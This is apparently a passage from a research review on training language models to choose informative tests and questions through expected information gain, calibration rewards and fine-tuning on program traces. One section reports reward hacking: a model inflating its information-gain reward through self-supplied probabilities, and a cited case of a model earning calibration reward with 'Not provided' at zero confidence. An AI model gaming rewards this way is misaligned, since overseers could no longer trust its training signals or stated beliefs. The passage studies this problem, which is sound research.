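This method needed 30 to 40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach a given level of belief in the right conclusion. It did only slightly better than Claude Opus 5, which was simply asked to pick an experiment. The researchers' headline claim, that their method is 2.5 times as efficient as the best frontier model, concerns the first experiment, where the method gained 0.155 bits, compared with at most 0.062 for any model asked to pick one directly and 0.023 for random choice. But the researchers also used a version of Ibis0 to measure these gains, which favours a method that chooses experiments according to Ibis0's beliefs.

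### Copying a tester that calculates the gain

The calculation can also produce traces for fine-tuning. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, wrote a program that tracks probabilities and asks the question with the highest expected gain. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the program's records from three kinds of puzzle. For comparison, they trained other student models on records from a program that updated its probabilities the same way but asked random questions.

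| Puzzle | Student of the random program | Student of the information-seeking program |
|---|---|---|
| Work out three hidden logic circuits | 50.0% | 92.0% |
| Find a user's favourite among 40 unseen films | 17.6% | 34.5% |

In the circuit puzzle, student models chose the most informative test about as often as their teachers did, whether the teacher chose well or badly. This is strong evidence that the habit transfers, because the students, puzzles and training method were the same and only the teacher's choice of tests differed. The result does not show that a confirmatory teacher would make a model worse than it was before training, since the untrained model solved none of the circuit puzzles.

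The skill also did not transfer to a new kind of puzzle. A student trained on two kinds and tested on the third did about as well as the untrained model, and in one case worse.

### When the right rule is missing

Expected information gain depends on which hypotheses are listed. Suppose Wason's rule had been "three different numbers", which is not among the four hypotheses above. The player tries 3-5-7 and then 4-8-20 and gets two "yes" answers, which leave only "any increasing numbers" on the list. Every further test then has an expected gain of 0 bits, including 6-4-2, which would expose the mistake. In this case, a reward for negative tests would encourage the player to try 6-4-2, but a reward for expected information gain would not.

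The player could reserve some probability for rules that nobody has thought of. If an unknown rule has a 10% chance of being right, and any given triple has a 50% chance of fitting it, then testing 6-4-2 is worth 0.19 bits, the same as testing 20-22-24. To prefer 6-4-2, the player needs some idea of what the other rule might be, which the DAX/MED task and the list of 12 rules seem to provide.

Kriz and colleagues showed how much the list matters by training one model on 100 mammals and another on 100 varied animals. When the list contains only mammals, "Is it a mammal?" earns no reward. In a general test, the mammal-trained model found 16.7% of the animals, while the model trained on varied animals found 41.3%. On animals that were not mammals, the mammal-trained model did worse than it had before training.

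A program can also revise its list as results arrive. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps a small pool of rules, each written in English and in Python. After each result, a language model proposes revised rules, and the program reweights each rule by how well it fits all the results so far. The program chooses experiments by their expected information gain over this pool.

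This helps, but a reasoner with a small pool of hypotheses can still get stuck. People who see 30, 31 and 33 tend to conclude that the numbers are around 30, and they keep that idea even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 suggest multiples of three. The program reproduced this pattern. So a reasoner can hold on to its first idea because it is considering too few alternatives, even if it has no preference for that idea.

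### Beliefs that the model supplies

If the model being trained supplies the probabilities, it may be able to raise its reward without choosing better tests. It could test 8-10-12 and report a 50% chance that the rule is "all numbers below ten". The test would then appear to yield 1 bit of information.

Other rewards have led to similar problems or concerns. In a case study in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model earned reward for accurate confidence by giving answers such as "Not provided" with a confidence of 0. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards questions for how much the replies change the model's next action, and it raises the concern that broad questions could draw long replies and earn reward without obtaining the missing information.

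A model can also undervalue a test because it is honestly overconfident. If it gives "even numbers rising by two" a probability of 97%, and the other three rules 1% each, it will value 3-5-7 at only 0.14 bits. It will then have little reason to run the test, even if its confidence is unjustified. The table of GPT-4o's results shows the practical effect of mistaken beliefs. When the program kept hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, calculating the gain did worse on animals and things than simply asking for a question.

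Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, had the model being trained supply both the hypotheses and the answer probabilities. They also rewarded correct guesses, because information gain does not measure whether the search succeeds. Their method more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's success in Twenty Questions, but its accuracy on MediQ rose only from 46.7% to 47.6%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 54.1% to 54.2%.

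Kriz and colleagues trained Gemma with the same kind of reward, but without the bonus for correct guesses, and saw no improvement when the model asked questions without reasoning. Under the same condition, their own reward improved Gemma's performance on animals. This favours using probabilities from outside the model, although it is unclear whether Gemma's beliefs were inaccurate or changed during training in ways that inflated the reward.

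### Using the result

A model can choose a good test and still fail to use the answer. In the film puzzle, students that had learned only the program's questions and recommendations found the user's favourite 8.5% of the time. Giving them the program's own questions and answers hardly helped. But a Bayesian calculation that made the recommendation from the students' questions recovered much of the program's success, so the students had collected useful evidence but could not work out what it implied. Students that also learned to write out the program's beliefs reached the 34.5% in the table.

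Written beliefs can also be wrong. In about 2% of games of a word-guessing puzzle, student models mistakenly crossed the right word off their list. They then repeated one wrong guess until the game ended, despite being told each time that it was wrong. The program never made such a mistake, so its traces contained no example of recovering from one.

The agents in Zhang and Li's study sometimes kept an answer that the data contradicted, but when Igoe and colleagues revealed biology results to models one at a time, nearly every model changed its stated probability too much on average. For Qwen3 without reasoning or further training, the changes in log odds were about eight times larger than the results justified. The models were judging hypotheses that someone else had supplied. The average also combines supportive and contrary results, so it could hide a reluctance to accept contrary ones.

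Training Ibis0 to state accurate probabilities largely corrected the size of these changes in one version of the model. The reward was 1 − (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The model could not earn this reward with a non-answer, because the hypothesis was fixed in advance. But when the researchers simply asked this version to pick the next experiment, it chose no better than models without the training.
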